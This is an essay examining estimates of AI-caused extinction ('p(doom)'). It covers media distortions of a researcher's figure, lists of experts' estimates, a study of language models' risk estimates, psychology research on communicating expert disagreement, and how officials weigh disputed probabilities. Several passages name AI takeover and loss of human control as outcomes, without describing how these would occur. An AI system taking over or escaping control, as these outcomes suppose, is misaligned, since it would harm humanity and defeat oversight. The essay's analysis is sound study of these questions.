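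- CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (2026) left out the deadline.
- 650 KENI's *Anthropic Researcher Warns AI Could 'Kill All Humans' Soon* (2026), from a radio station in Alaska, replaced both the number and the deadline with "soon".
- The News International's *Anthropic researchers warn 'AI could kill all humans'* (2026) turned one researcher into several. The line below the headline also changed "the next decade" to "the decade", which readers could take to mean by 2030. The article's first paragraph got both right.
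- Maxwell (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’*, turned "more than 10%" into 10%. The summary of her article added "without proper safeguards", a condition that was not in Hubinger's post. It would make his figure a conditional forecast, and his overall estimate could then be below 10%.
- Scribner (2026), in *Here's how AI could kill us all*, an explainer for Axios, began with AI researchers acknowledging a "non-zero chance" of extinction in the next decade. LeCun's figure of below 0.01% would fit that description too.

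The BBC's opening sentence, quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic Researcher Believes More Than 10% Chance AI 'Could Kill All Humans'* (2026), combined the "could" from Hubinger's first sentence with the number from his second. CBS News and Tom's Hardware did the same. Taken literally, "a 10% chance it could kill all humans" is the chance that AI will be able to kill everyone. That is higher than the chance that it will do so, which is almost certainly what Hubinger meant.

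Some articles also made agreement with Hubinger look more precise than it was. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) cites Paul Christiano, a pioneer of AI safety research, who warned of a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control". That isn't the same as extinction, and the quoted words contain no number. Zeteo ran a headline about nine experts warning that AI could kill us all "very soon". One of them, Jason Wolfe of OpenAI, had written that he didn't know his probabilities for "literal extinction". Zeteo had picked the nine because they were warning about AI, so their agreement is little evidence of what other researchers think.

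Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reported that many people took Hubinger's post for a public-relations blunder or for fear marketing before Anthropic's public share sale. But it said influential figures had held his position for years, and cited estimates from Geoffrey Hinton (10–20%), Elon Musk (20%) and Dario Amodei (25%). These estimates are good evidence that Hubinger's worry was not new, but weaker evidence for his number, because Amodei's was the chance of things going "really, really badly" and Axios gave no deadline for Hinton's or Musk's. The deadline matters because someone can consistently put the chance of extinction at 20% in the long run and 2% within ten years.

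Critics changed the number as well. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, quoted Hubinger's "within the next decade" correctly, but a few lines later described his 10% as the chance that AI will destroy us "by 2030". If the risk were the same every year, 10% over ten years would be only about 4% by the end of 2030, so she more than doubled the estimate she was criticizing.

Her main argument doesn't depend on the date. She calls such a figure "a hunch with a percent sign" because nobody has measured anything, and says readers have to trust the speaker's reputation instead of a method. She is right about extinction estimates. But she also claims experts' guesses are no better than anyone else's, which was not true of the short-term questions in the 2022 persuasion tournament.

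### Lists of famous people's estimates

Journalists and campaigners often line up well-known people by their p(doom). Christiano's entry shows what such a list can hide. In April 2023 he published separate probabilities for several outcomes, which *Graphical Representations of Paul Christiano’s Doom Model* reproduces:

| Outcome | Probability |
|---|---|
| AI takes over | 22% |
| Most humans die for other reasons, such as a more destructive war, during or soon after the arrival of powerful AI | 9% |
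| Humanity ruins its future in some other way, such as a permanent dystopia | 15% |
| Total: humanity has "irreversibly messed up our future" within ten years of building powerful AI | 46% |

He put the chance that most humans die because of an AI takeover at 11%, half of the 22%. Adding the 9% from the second row gives a 20% chance that most humans die. The other 26 of the 46 percentage points cover outcomes in which most people survive. The ten years begin when someone builds AI powerful enough to make human labor obsolete, so the total isn't tied to a calendar date.

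A list has room for only one of these numbers. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) gives 46% for Christiano, and another popular list rounds this to 50%. Readers who take p(doom) to mean extinction will think he was more than twice as pessimistic about human survival as he actually was. Christiano had warned that he might say 33%, 50% or 66% on different days, and asked readers to treat his figures as having half a significant digit.

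Other entries have equally odd origins. Jan Leike, a safety researcher at Anthropic, appears on one list with 10–90%. The range comes from a conversation quoted in *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, on the companion website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The interviewer offered the range as his own guess, and Leike said he would probably give the same one. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, has 10–90% on one list and 50% on Grey and Segerie's. The 10–90% comes from his remark that he had little sympathy for anyone who put the odds of an AI takeover below 10% or above 90%, assuming very powerful AI arrived soon. Hinton told CNN in August 2026 that anybody estimating such probabilities is "really just making a wild guess". Scribner prints that remark directly below Hinton's 10–20%, but most lists have only the number.

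People appear on lists of risk estimates because they are famous and have named a figure, so they aren't a representative sample of experts. Of the 12 people on Grey and Segerie's list, three put the risk above 80% and only two put it below 10%. Among the researchers surveyed in 2023, about 5% put it above 70% and 53% put it below 10%. The title of a 2026 forum post, *P(doom) ranges from 10% to 99% depending on who you ask*, left out everyone below 10%. A reader objected that this excluded many people, and it would exclude more than half of the researchers surveyed in 2023.

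Some compilers warn readers about these problems. PauseAI's *List of p(doom) values*, from a group that campaigns for a halt to AI development, notes that people use different definitions and often give no deadline. But it ranks the figures alongside Russian roulette, a gunshot wound to the chest and the yearly risk of a shark attack, which makes them look comparable.

A list kept by AI Impacts is much better, because each entry gives the outcome, the year and the source. It includes two estimates the philosopher Toby Ord made in 2020: a 10% chance of an existential catastrophe from unaligned AI by 2120, and a 20% chance that humanity loses control of its future or doesn't survive if something more intelligent than people is created this century. The two agree fairly well if such an intelligence has about an even chance of arriving. The list also includes a 10% estimate from Christiano in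 2019, but he was estimating how much worse the future would be, on average, because of a failure to align AI. That could mean a 10% chance of losing all of the future's value or a certain loss of a tenth of it.

### What a signature shows

An open letter can avoid the problems of reporting numbers by leaving them out. In 2023 the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", like reducing the risks of pandemics and nuclear war. Grey and Segerie say that hundreds of AI experts signed it.

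Those experts agreed on what should be a priority, which people can do even when their probability estimates differ widely. With eight billion people alive, even a 0.1% chance of extinction amounts to eight million expected deaths, which many people would consider reason enough to sign. The center's director, Dan Hendrycks, has put his p(doom) above 80%. A reader can't tell from the statement whether most signatories are closer to his estimate or to 0.1%.

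A letter also has no response rate, because it shows how many people signed but not how many read it and refused. The number of signatures can show that a view is common enough to take seriously, which was useful in 2023, but not what share of the field holds it.

In the July 2026 letter *Pacing the Frontier*, 1,171 signatories from leading AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. The letter warns of "a real risk" that AI's abilities will outrun people's capacity to understand or control it, but gives no probability and does not mention extinction. The signatories asked only for the means to carry out a slowdown, not for a slowdown itself.

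Seventy-six signatories added comments, and their reasons for signing differ widely. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that "to survive, we must coordinate to slow down the race". John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, signed to help establish that coordination might be needed, and wanted companies to start designing it voluntarily. Laura Weidinger of Google objected to a "mindless race" without assurances that the technology would serve the public interest. Edward Hughes of Inherent wanted time to understand how AI changes society. A headline such as "1,171 AI workers fear extinction" would fit Gao's comment, but not necessarily the other three.

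Signatories' p(doom) estimates also differ, even within one company. Three signatories from Anthropic have figures on popular lists: Benjamin Mann with 0–10%, Amodei with 10–25% and Leike with 10–90%. They may have had different outcomes in mind, but they evidently didn't need to agree on a probability to support the same request. An official deciding whether to fund such tools may find their shared support more useful than an average of their estimates.

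### Chatbots agree on 10%

Chatbots' answers about AI risk vary far less than researchers' answers do. On November 6, 2026, Kauk put the main extinction question from the 2023 survey, word for word, to large language models, the systems behind chatbots. He analyzed answers from 241 models from 33 developers. Each answer included a probability, a 90% confidence range, a short explanation and the most likely of four causes. He asked each model five times at every available setting for how long it reasons before answering, and averaged the five answers. The comparison below uses the models' default settings.

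| | Language models | AI researchers, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 241 | 1,321 |
| Median | 10.0% | 5% |
| Mean | 10.2% | 16.2% |
| Middle 90% | 3.5–15.8% | 0–70% |
| Standard deviation | 4.6 points | 23.0 points |

The models' standard deviation was a fifth of the researchers'. Averaging five answers removes some random variation, but this explains little of the gap. Kauk's figures on how much a model's answers varied between runs imply that single answers would have had a standard deviation of about six points, still only a quarter of the researchers'.

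Estimates from newer models varied less but were not higher. The standard deviation was 5.5 points for models released before March 5, 2026, and 3.4 for those released since. The typical estimate rose with price, from 7.0% for the cheapest models to 13.2% for the most expensive. Price is a rough sign of ability, so more capable models may give higher estimates. Letting a model reason for longer barely changed its best estimate, but the maximum setting raised the top of its range by 2.7 points compared with medium. In 88% of answers, the most likely cause given was loss of control over AI.

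Kauk thinks the answers plausibly reflect an average of what people have written, shaped by how companies train their models to behave, rather than independent judgments. The models referred to surveys, experts, forecasters or similar sources in 18% of the explanations. He concludes that AI systems may "convey a consensus on AI risk that does not exist among humans".

Kauk leaves open the possibility that models are beginning to understand their own abilities. The closer agreement among newer models and the higher estimates from expensive ones would fit this. But newer models may also agree because they learned from more of the same texts or because companies train them in similar ways. Kauk suggests testing this by withholding published estimates from a model's training data and seeing whether its answer changes.

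The study has clear limits, most of which he lists. He used one English prompt through one platform. The models may have been trained on the survey question and its published results, and a model's output is not a belief. He asked the models only for their own estimates.

Chatbots that give similar estimates may all be repeating the same human writing, in which case asking another would add almost nothing. But someone who asks three chatbots and gets 8%, 10% and 12% will probably think that three well-informed sources have reached nearly the same conclusion. They would also get a poor idea of what researchers think, since half of the researchers answered 5% or less, while only about one model in twenty went below 3.5%. A chatbot might do much better if asked how far apart researchers' estimates are, but Kauk did not test that question.

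## What the public makes of expert disagreement

People who summarize expert opinion sometimes leave out disagreement for fear that readers will stop trusting the experts. Psychologists have tested this fear in dozens of experiments, though nearly all were about vaccines, climate change, food or official statistics rather than AI. The results depend on whether people read that the size of a risk is uncertain ("between 1% and 20%") or that experts disagree about it (one puts it at 1%, another at 20%).

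### Ranges and trust

Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues found in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (2020) that adding a range to a number lowers trust in it only slightly. They ran five experiments with 5,780 people in all. In one, 1,122 people read a short text about unemployment in Britain, tigers in India or global warming. Some saw only a figure, such as 1,484,000 unemployed. Others also saw a range (1,413,000 to 1,555,000) or a sentence saying that the figure was uncertain and "could be somewhat higher or lower". On a seven-point scale, average trust in the figure was 4.5 alone, 4.3 with the range and 3.5 with the sentence.

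Researchers usually report such effects as Cohen's d, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation of individual answers. These are the combined results of the four online experiments, compared with a figure on its own:

| Added to the figure | Perceived uncertainty | Trust in the figure | Trust in its source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numerical range | +0.43 | −0.15 | −0.03 |
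| Verbal statement | +0.88 | −0.55 | −0.21 |

If answers follow a bell curve, a d of 0.15 means that about 54% of the time, a random person who saw no range would trust the figure more than a random person who saw one, compared with 50% if the range had no effect. For the verbal statement, the d of 0.55 corresponds to 65%.

The fifth experiment took place on the BBC News website in October 2019. Some of the 1,531 readers who took part saw that unemployment had risen to 3.9%, and others saw "an estimated 3.9% (between 3.7% and 4.1%)". The range made the figure seem slightly less certain (d = 0.19) but had no detectable effect on trust in the figure or in the statisticians.

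The word "estimated" alone did not make people see a figure as uncertain, so "an estimated 5%" chance of AI catastrophe probably conveys no more doubt than "5%". Giving a range without a central figure lowered trust in the number by about 0.36, while giving both had no significant effect. When van der Bles and colleagues halved or doubled the width of a range, people's sense of how uncertain the number was did not change significantly, so readers with nothing to compare a range with may not notice that it is unusually wide.

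Later work mostly agrees. *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* (Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues, 2023) reports a survey experiment with 10,519 people, which found that giving a range around COVID-19 figures may slightly lower trust in the number but does not affect trust in its source. *The impact of uncertainty communication on trust in its sources* (Dries, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) combined 28 studies, 23 of which had individually found no effect on trust in the source, and found no overall effect either. But most of the 28 studies used invented communicators, and people may react differently to a real official they already like or dislike.

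An average effect near zero can also result from people reacting in opposite ways. The review *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* describes studies of range estimates in which 25% to 49% of participants took the range as a sign of honesty and competence, while 8% to 20% took it as a sign of the opposite.

AI Impacts' *Paper Summary* of the 2020 experiments says that expressing uncertainty in numbers to the public "is fine". This summarizes the paper fairly, but most of the experiments were about measured quantities such as unemployment. People may react differently to the spread of AI researchers' answers about extinction, where the middle 90% ranged from 0% to 70%, than to a margin of error.

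### What people see inside a range

Readers who see only a range have to guess which values in it are more likely. Nathan Dieckmann and colleagues studied these guesses in three experiments published in 2015. Some people assumed that all the values were equally likely, while others thought the middle values were more likely. People who were good with numbers more often pictured something like a bell curve. Adding a best estimate next to the range encouraged this interpretation, and adding a simple graph made people's interpretations more alike.

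The answers about extinction follow neither a flat nor a bell-shaped distribution. A reader who sees only "0% to 70%" and assumes either one will put the center at 35%, seven times the actual median.

*A review of the effects of uncertainty in public science communication* (Gustafson and Rice, 2020) describes a 2017 study by Dieckmann and colleagues in which people shown ranges about climate change or gun control tended to choose the interpretation that best fitted their worldview. If the same happens with AI, a reader who already fears it will focus on the 70%, a reader who thinks the fear is silly will focus on the 0%, and both will feel that the experts have confirmed their view.

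It is less clear whether prior opinions also change how uncertainty affects trust. In one of the experiments by van der Bles and colleagues, about 1,050 people read about migration to Britain. Those who favored immigration trusted the figures more, but giving a range affected both sides' trust in the same way. Dries, McDowell and colleagues (2025) argue in *The effect of uncertainty communication on public trust depends on belief–evidence consistency* that people who already agree with a finding trust it less when it comes with doubts, while people who disagree with it trust it more. If so, a caveat about AI estimates would somewhat lower trust among readers who share the estimate and somewhat raise it among those who don't.

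### When experts conflict

Gustafson and Rice reviewed 48 publications, which covered 68 experiments and 38,947 participants, and sorted them by the kind of uncertainty that people read about. Disagreement among experts or in the evidence had harmful effects in 17 publications and beneficial overall effects in none. Ranges and probabilities had either beneficial effects or no effect. Statements that something was still unknown had mixed effects. The reviewers suggest that disagreement has worse effects because only disagreement gives people direct evidence against the claim, by telling them that some experts reject it.

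These studies count an effect as negative if people believe a message less, find it less credible or become less willing to follow its advice. Any of these would set back a vaccination campaign. But if half of the experts reject a claim, readers who learn this should believe it less, so a "negative effect" in an experiment may reflect good reasoning.

The effects are also small. Guo, Liu and Chen (2025), in *A Meta-Analysis Synthesizing the Effects of Three Uncertainty Types in Science Communication*, averaged effects from 43 articles with 62,895 participants. Disagreement made people notice uncertainty much more than ranges and other technical kinds of uncertainty did (d = 0.41 against 0.13). Yet it made attitudes toward the message less favorable by only 0.12, compared with 0.15 for technical uncertainty, and neither clearly affected credibility. The 0.15 figure comes from only three results,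 so it doesn't show that ranges are worse, but it makes it hard to argue that disagreement is far more damaging.

The topic may matter more than either review can show. *The effects of uncertainty frames in three science communication topics* (Gustafson and Rice, 2019) compared four kinds of uncertainty in one experiment with 2,247 Americans. Disagreement did some harm when the topic was climate change, but none when it was labels on genetically modified food or hazards from machinery. These results don't show whether disagreement about AI would do harm.

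### Vague agreement and precise conflict

Suppose two experts agree that a treatment has a 25% to 75% chance of working, while another two give exact figures, one 25% and the other 75%. A patient has about the same information in both cases. But in the three studies in *Conflict aversion*, Smithson (1999) found that people generally preferred sources who were vague but agreed, and considered conflicting sources less credible.

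The preference for vague agreement over conflict nearly disappeared when the outcome was bad, with people split almost evenly between the two. Since an AI catastrophe is about as bad as outcomes get, people reading reports about it may show little conflict aversion in Smithson's sense.

How people react to conflicting information also depends on what they compare it with. In the experiments in *Divergent attitudes toward ambiguous and conflicting information*, people choosing between a vague gamble and a conflicting one overwhelmingly avoided the conflicting one. But when they weighed either gamble against a smaller, certain payment, they treated the two alike, apparently because they interpreted the conflict as a range. News readers usually see only one version of a story, which is closer to the second situation.

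Disagreement among experts may also make people more pessimistic. In a 2007 study, Laure Cabantous asked 78 French actuaries to price insurance against losses. They charged more when the probability of a loss was uncertain, and more when experts gave conflicting estimates than when the forecast was imprecise. The economist Kip Viscusi had found a similar tendency among the public, who leaned toward the more alarming of two conflicting estimates. One explanation is that people who feel they must pick one estimate choose the more cautious one. In a later experiment, Cabantous and two colleagues found that people gave extra weight to advisers who sounded certain.

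These findings make it less clear that news of disagreement will make the public complacent about AI. A reader who learns that one researcher puts the risk of catastrophe at 1% and another at 20% might dismiss both estimates, or might prepare for the 20%. The experiments on insurance and the reviews of science communication suggest different conclusions, probably because they measured different things. Unlike a newspaper reader, who can ignore the question, an insurer who believes neither expert still has to set a price.

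### Telling people about a consensus

If disagreement lowers belief in a claim, news of agreement ought to raise it. Sander van der Linden and colleagues built this idea into the gateway belief model. In the model, people who learn that nearly all experts agree raise their estimate of the agreement, which strengthens their own belief and concern and, in turn, their support for action. The researchers tested the model in 2015 on 1,104 Americans. Participants who read that 97% of climate scientists had concluded that humans are causing climate change raised their estimate of the consensus by about 13 percentage points on average. A 2019 replication with more than 6,000 people supported the model.

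In 2022, Aart van Stekelenburg and colleagues combined the results of 43 experiments on climate change, vaccines and genetically modified food. Telling people that scientists agree raised their estimates of scientific agreement by 0.55 standard deviations, but their own belief in the facts by only 0.12.

Dan Kahan, a law professor at Yale who studies how group loyalties affect people's views of science, objected that the 2015 experiment had not shown even that much. In his reanalysis, the message changed what people thought scientists believed, but people who saw it did not end up with clearly different beliefs or policy views from people who didn't. The model's supporters replied that the effect was indirect. People who think scientists agree do tend to accept climate change, but a correlation between two opinions measured in the same survey doesn't show that one caused the other. The later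 experiments give better evidence of a direct effect on beliefs, though the effect is small.

Telling people that experts agree can also backfire, because those who suspect scientists of colluding may see near-unanimity as proof. In a 2014 experiment that Gustafson and Rice describe, Michaël Aklin and Johannes Urpelainen varied the share of experts said to agree on an environmental policy, with figures such as 60%, 80% and 98%. Greater agreement increased support among people who trusted scientists and reduced it among people who didn't.

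There is no such consensus on the probability of AI catastrophe. A communicator could accurately report agreement on other questions from the 2023 survey of AI researchers. For example, 86% thought the spread of false information by AI deserved substantial or extreme concern.

### False balance

News reports can also hide a consensus by giving each side equal space. The psychologist Derek Koehler tested this in 2016 using the opinions of a panel of economists. The Narwhal's *We're easily confused about what experts really think, new research shows* gives two of his examples. In one, 93 experts agreed that a carbon tax would reduce emissions effectively, five were uncertain and two disagreed. In the other, 38 agreed that a higher minimum wage would make it harder for low-skilled workers to find jobs, 27 were uncertain and 36 disagreed.

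All participants saw how many experts took each side of each question. Those who also read a comment from an expert on each side were worse at telling the nearly unanimous questions from the divided ones, apparently because they gave the two comments more weight than the count.

Megan Imundo and David Rapp (2022) found a similar effect for climate change. People who read two opposing views presented as equally valid gave lower estimates of the scientific consensus. A weight-of-evidence statement, which tells readers how strongly the evidence or expert opinion favors one side, reduced the influence of the weaker side. Studies of the false claim that vaccines cause autism give similar results. Gustafson and Rice report that coverage suggesting uncertainty about vaccine safety made people more doubtful and made scientists seem more divided. When the article also included a weight-of-evidence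 statement, people saw less disagreement among scientists.

A television debate about AI could easily create false balance. If a producer invited Yann LeCun, who puts the risk below 0.01%, and Roman Yampolskiy, who puts it above 99.9%, viewers might conclude that researchers are split between dismissing the danger and expecting doom. The presenter could correct this by reporting that, of every 100 researchers who answered the 2023 survey, 53 put the risk below 10%, about 42 put it between 10% and 70%, and about five put it higher. Koehler's results suggest that viewers would still remember the two guests better.

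The presenter also shouldn't call that count of AI researchers' estimates the "weight of evidence", because it shows only how opinion is distributed. The 97% figure for climate change, by contrast, reflects a large body of measurements.

### Experiments about AI

There appears to be no published experiment comparing people told that AI experts agree about the risk of catastrophe with people told that they disagree. The closest is *How Scientific Consensus Messaging Promotes Public Support for Socially Good AI* (2026), which reports two preregistered experiments on messages about scientific consensus. The messages made people perceive more agreement among scientists. This perception was linked to more favorable beliefs and more hope, and through these to greater support for AI research. Kahan's objection applies here too, because the reported effects on support are indirect. The messages were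 also about beneficial uses of AI, and hearing that experts agree AI is dangerous might frighten people instead of giving them hope.

An April 2026 experiment with 635 Chinese adults varied who described the risks of AI (Zhang, 2026, *Data for: Who Defines the Risks of Artificial Intelligence?*). The sources included scientists, governments, AI companies and AI itself, but the experiment did not vary how much experts agreed. The Harvard book talk survey by Kestin and Soares had no comparison group that heard a different message.

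Any claim about how the public would react to disagreement over AI catastrophe rests on studies of other subjects, mostly climate and health. An inexpensive experiment could test the reaction directly. One group would see the median estimate of 5%, a second would see the median and the middle 90% of answers, and a third would see the median and the most common reasons for high and low estimates. Each group would then be asked how worried they were, how much they trusted the surveyed researchers and how far apart they thought those researchers were. The last question matters because a summary could preserve trust by leaving people misinformed about the disagreement.

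### Saying so now or being found out later

Communicators can disclose expert disagreement and lose a little trust now, or omit it and risk losing more if people later find out. The evidence for this later loss comes mainly from experiments on communication about COVID-19 vaccines.

In November 2020, Batteux, Bilovich and colleagues asked 328 British adults to imagine a government announcement about a new vaccine (*Negative consequences of failing to communicate uncertainties during a pandemic*, 2022). Half read that it was 60% effective and would "significantly drive down the infection rate". The others read that it was between 50% and 70% effective, that the data did not allow a more precise figure and that it would "hopefully" reduce infections. The two groups trusted the speaker equally at first. Everyone then learned that the best research put the figure nearer 40%. Trust fell in both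 groups, but further among those who had read the confident version, leaving a gap of 0.34 standard deviations.

The cautious announcement was also wrong, since 40% lies outside its range, but it still protected some trust. The two announcements differed in several ways, though, so the benefit may have come from the range, the explanation or the less boastful tone.

*Public reactions to communication of uncertainty*, by Stedtnitz, Szewach and Johns, used a cleaner design with 2,165 British adults in December 2020. Everyone saw the same central estimate of a hypothetical vaccine's safety or effectiveness, and some also saw a confidence interval. The interval did not reduce belief in the figures or willingness to take the vaccine. When later results were worse than the estimate but just inside the interval, people who had seen the interval lost less confidence in the vaccine. However, the study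 measured belief in the vaccine, not trust in the government that had recommended it.

In *When evidence changes*, Dries, McDowell and colleagues told 800 people that a health authority had found no link between a vaccine and heart muscle inflammation, and then that new data showed a link. The authority lost less trust if it had admitted uncertainty at the start, and explaining the reason for the uncertainty did not appear to do any harm.

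Three experiments with the same result are fairly good evidence that admitting uncertainty reduces the damage when an estimate proves wrong. They are much weaker evidence about the effects of hiding a dispute. In all three, the communicator either stated or left out doubts about a finding, and no participant learned that experts had disagreed in private while appearing to agree in public. People might forgive that more easily than a wrong number, or they might consider it a deception. The scenarios were also hypothetical, and all concerned one kind of product during one pandemic. *Uncertainty communication, trust and health promotion* calls for research on long-term effects, which these studies could not measure.

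Real cases more closely resemble a hidden dispute, but they are harder to interpret. Social Science Space's *There is a cost to being honest about science* (2025) describes the 2009 theft of thousands of emails from climate researchers at the University of East Anglia. The emails alarmed some members of the public when they were published. Nobody knows how the same people would have reacted if the researchers had made their arguments public themselves. As an example of openness reducing trust, the essay says that people's trust in American doctors fell after a 2013 law made doctors disclose their links to drug companies.

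*The impact of nontransparent health communication during the COVID-19 pandemic* reports a survey of 763 people who were hesitant about COVID-19 vaccines. Almost 35% said that communication from scientists and politicians had made them more skeptical of vaccines in general, and about 61% of those felt that key information had been missing. People may be wrong about why they hold their opinions, and someone who already distrusted vaccines had an obvious reason to blame scientists and politicians.

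A short warning may reduce the harm to people's opinions of experts when guidance later changes. *A brief forewarning intervention overcomes negative effects of salient changes* (Gretton, Meyers and colleagues, 2021) reports a study of 300 people in which drawing attention to inconsistencies in COVID-19 guidance damaged opinions of experts. In later work, the researchers found that a brief forewarning could offset this kind of damage.

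Disagreement about AI risk can't really be kept from the public, because researchers argue about it on social media and the survey data are free to download. Someone who reads that "experts put the risk at 5%" may soon read that a researcher at Anthropic puts it above 10% within a decade, and wonder whether someone was hiding something. If the first report had added that 47% of the researchers gave a figure of 10% or more, the second would have been less surprising.

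## How officials handle disputed probabilities

In spring 2011, American intelligence agencies suspected that Osama bin Laden was living in a compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan. President Barack Obama asked his advisers how likely that was. The head of the CIA team hunting bin Laden put the chance as high as 95%, and Michael Morell, a senior CIA official, said 60%. Most of the others were near 80%, but a few said 40% or 30%. *Handling and Mishandling Estimative Probability* (Friedman and Zeckhauser, 2014) takes these figures from published accounts of the meetings.

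Obama complained that the discussion of whether Osama bin Laden was in the compound had given him "not more certainty but more confusion", and concluded that the odds were about even. A week after the raid, he called it "a 55-45 situation" on television, according to the radio station WUSF (2014). An official who receives estimates of the probability of AI catastrophe has the same problem, but the estimates vary much more and the official can't soon find out who was right.

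### Would an average have helped?

Friedman and Zeckhauser argue that a range of probabilities always implies a single one. Suppose you have to choose between two urns that look identical, and you win a prize if you draw a red marble. In one urn 40% of the marbles are red, and in the other 80%. Your chance of winning is 60%, because you are equally likely to pick either urn. Anyone who calls it 50% is assuming, without reason, that you are three times as likely to pick the worse urn as the better one.

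The same reasoning applies to advisers who seem equally credible. The average of 40%, 60%, 80% and 95% is 69%, well above Obama's figure. He could also have given some advisers more weight. The lowest estimate came from a "Red Team" whose job was to argue against the evidence, so Friedman and Zeckhauser would discount it. The highest came from the person leading the hunt, who may have been too attached to the theory. Leaving out both estimates barely changes the average, which becomes 70%.

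They suggest two reasons why Obama's figure was lower. People tend to choose a more cautious probability when advisers disagree about it, and they tend to fall back on 50% when a question is complicated. *The Point Of Probabilities*, an extract on the economist John Kay's website, argues instead that Obama meant he had to decide without knowing whether bin Laden was there, not that the probability was 0.5. If so, an average would not have addressed his complaint, but 69% would still have been a better guide to his decision than 50%.

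A plain average makes sense only if everyone has seen the same evidence. Morell said the advisers had all seen the same evidence and differed because of their past experience. He was wary because he had worked on the mistaken estimates of Iraq's weapons. If each adviser had held a separate piece of evidence, the right figure could have been higher or lower than all of their estimates.

The average probably wouldn't have changed Obama's decision. He ordered the raid believing the odds were about even, so he would presumably have ordered it at 69% too. The average could have mattered if the raid had seemed more dangerous and he had wanted, say, a 60% chance before risking it.

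President Obama also had to decide whether to wait for better intelligence, at the risk that bin Laden would notice the surveillance and leave. Friedman and Zeckhauser recommend that analysts report how far their estimate might move within a set time, which they call its responsiveness. In one of their examples, the estimate that bin Laden is in the house is 70%, the agencies have run out of ways to learn more, and in a month the estimate will be 60%, 70% or 80%. A president who would order the raid at 60% or higher gains nothing by waiting. In another example, the estimate is also 70%, but within the month there is a 35% chance of confirming that bin Laden is there, a 15% chance of ruling it out and a 50% chance of learning nothing. Waiting then has a 15% chance of preventing a raid on the wrong house.

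Experts who estimate the probability of AI catastrophe almost never state how much new evidence could change their estimates. A government deciding whether to restrict a new kind of AI system now or wait six months for test results would want to know whether any plausible result could change a 5% estimate to 1% or 20%. If no plausible result could do that, the tests would not be a reason to wait.

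### When the choice of average changes the decision

David Keith advised climate researchers to compare each expert's estimate with the level of risk at which a precaution becomes worth its cost. The same comparison works for combined estimates. If a safeguard is certain to prevent a catastrophe and costs 2% of what the catastrophe would destroy, it is worth buying whenever the risk is above 2%. If it works only half the time, the threshold doubles to 4%.

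The five invented experts' estimates of extinction risk from AI ranged from 0.1% to 90%. If a safeguard is worthwhile only when the risk is above 2%, all the simple rules for combining the estimates give results high enough to justify it, so the official doesn't need to choose among them. If the threshold is 7%, the arithmetic mean (23.2%) and trimmed mean (8.7%) justify it, but the median (5%) and the two geometric means (3.9% and 6.1%) do not.

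In the second case, whoever picks the rule makes the decision, perhaps without realizing it. Someone who wants the safeguard can report the mean, someone who opposes it can report the median, and both will have described the same answers correctly. The official should therefore choose a rule and give her reasons before she sees the results. Friedman and Zeckhauser's argument favors the arithmetic mean if she finds the five experts equally credible and they have all seen the same evidence. Extremizing, which assumes that the experts hold separate evidence, could lower the 6.1% to 0.9%, and she would then reject even the cheaper safeguard.

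### Dissents on the record

Intelligence agencies can also handle disagreement by recording it. A National Intelligence Estimate gives the joint judgment of the US agencies on an important question, and an agency that disagrees can include its own view in the text or in a footnote.

The October 2002 estimate on Iraq's weapons shows both the value of this practice and how easily it fails. Most agencies judged that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear weapons program. The State Department's intelligence bureau wrote that the evidence for this was not compelling. The Energy Department, which knew the most about centrifuges, doubted that the aluminum tubes Iraq was buying were meant for enriching uranium. After the invasion, inspectors found no active nuclear program.

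The public version of the estimate, released the same month, left out many of the caveats and the names of the dissenting agencies, the Senate's intelligence committee concluded in 2004. It also omitted one dissent entirely, about Iraq's unmanned aircraft. Members of Congress could read the dissents in the classified document, which was not available to voters.

A 2021 summary of intelligence on the origin of COVID-19 made the disagreement clearer. It reported that four agencies and the National Intelligence Council thought natural infection more likely, with low confidence. One agency favored a laboratory accident, with moderate confidence, and three could not decide. But the count of agencies did not give readers a probability or show how many analysts in each agency agreed with its position.

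Friedman and Zeckhauser also studied nearly 400 declassified National Intelligence Estimates. They concluded that analysts using standard methods try to eliminate uncertainty when they should assess it. They recommend giving the president one combined probability and one statement of responsiveness, because analysts can judge their colleagues' credibility better than he can. This would have spared Obama some confusion, but on its own it would also hide the kind of dissent that turned out to be right about Iraq. An agency could easily give the combined figure for the immediate decision and print the main dissent, with its reasons, underneath.

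Replacing the number with a vague word would not help. Friedman and Zeckhauser point out that if "remote" means anything from 0% to 10%, a reader with no other information should treat it as 5%. An analyst who uses the word to mean one in a million would then overstate the danger by a factor of 50,000.

### Are extinction estimates fit for policy?

Some critics think that governments should ignore these probabilities. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue that a government should not limit its citizens' freedom on the basis of beliefs that reasonable people can reject, so it must be able to explain any probability it acts on. A ban on releasing AI models openly, for example, would burden people who had hoped to use them.

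Officials then look for an acceptable explanation of the probabilities and find none. There are no past cases to count, and the nearest comparisons, such as animal extinctions and the industrial revolution, are little help in judging whether people will lose control of a superintelligent machine. AI also lacks a theory like the one astronomers use to estimate the risk from large asteroids. Astronomers have never seen a large asteroid hit, but they have observed thousands of small impacts and understand the physics that connects the two.

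That leaves personal judgment, which varies widely. In the 2022 persuasion tournament, the middle half of the AI experts put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 between 0.25% and 12%, while three-quarters of the superforecasters put it at 1% or less. Narayanan and Kapoor read the forecasters' written reasons and found the same kind of speculation anyone might offer.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a good track record can't settle the matter either, because overestimates of remote risks are almost impossible to detect. They compare two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event. One always reports it, but the other never goes below 1%, even for an event with a chance of one in a million. They calculate that it would take about a hundred million forecasts to show reliably that the first is better under the logarithmic score, and about a trillion under the Brier score.

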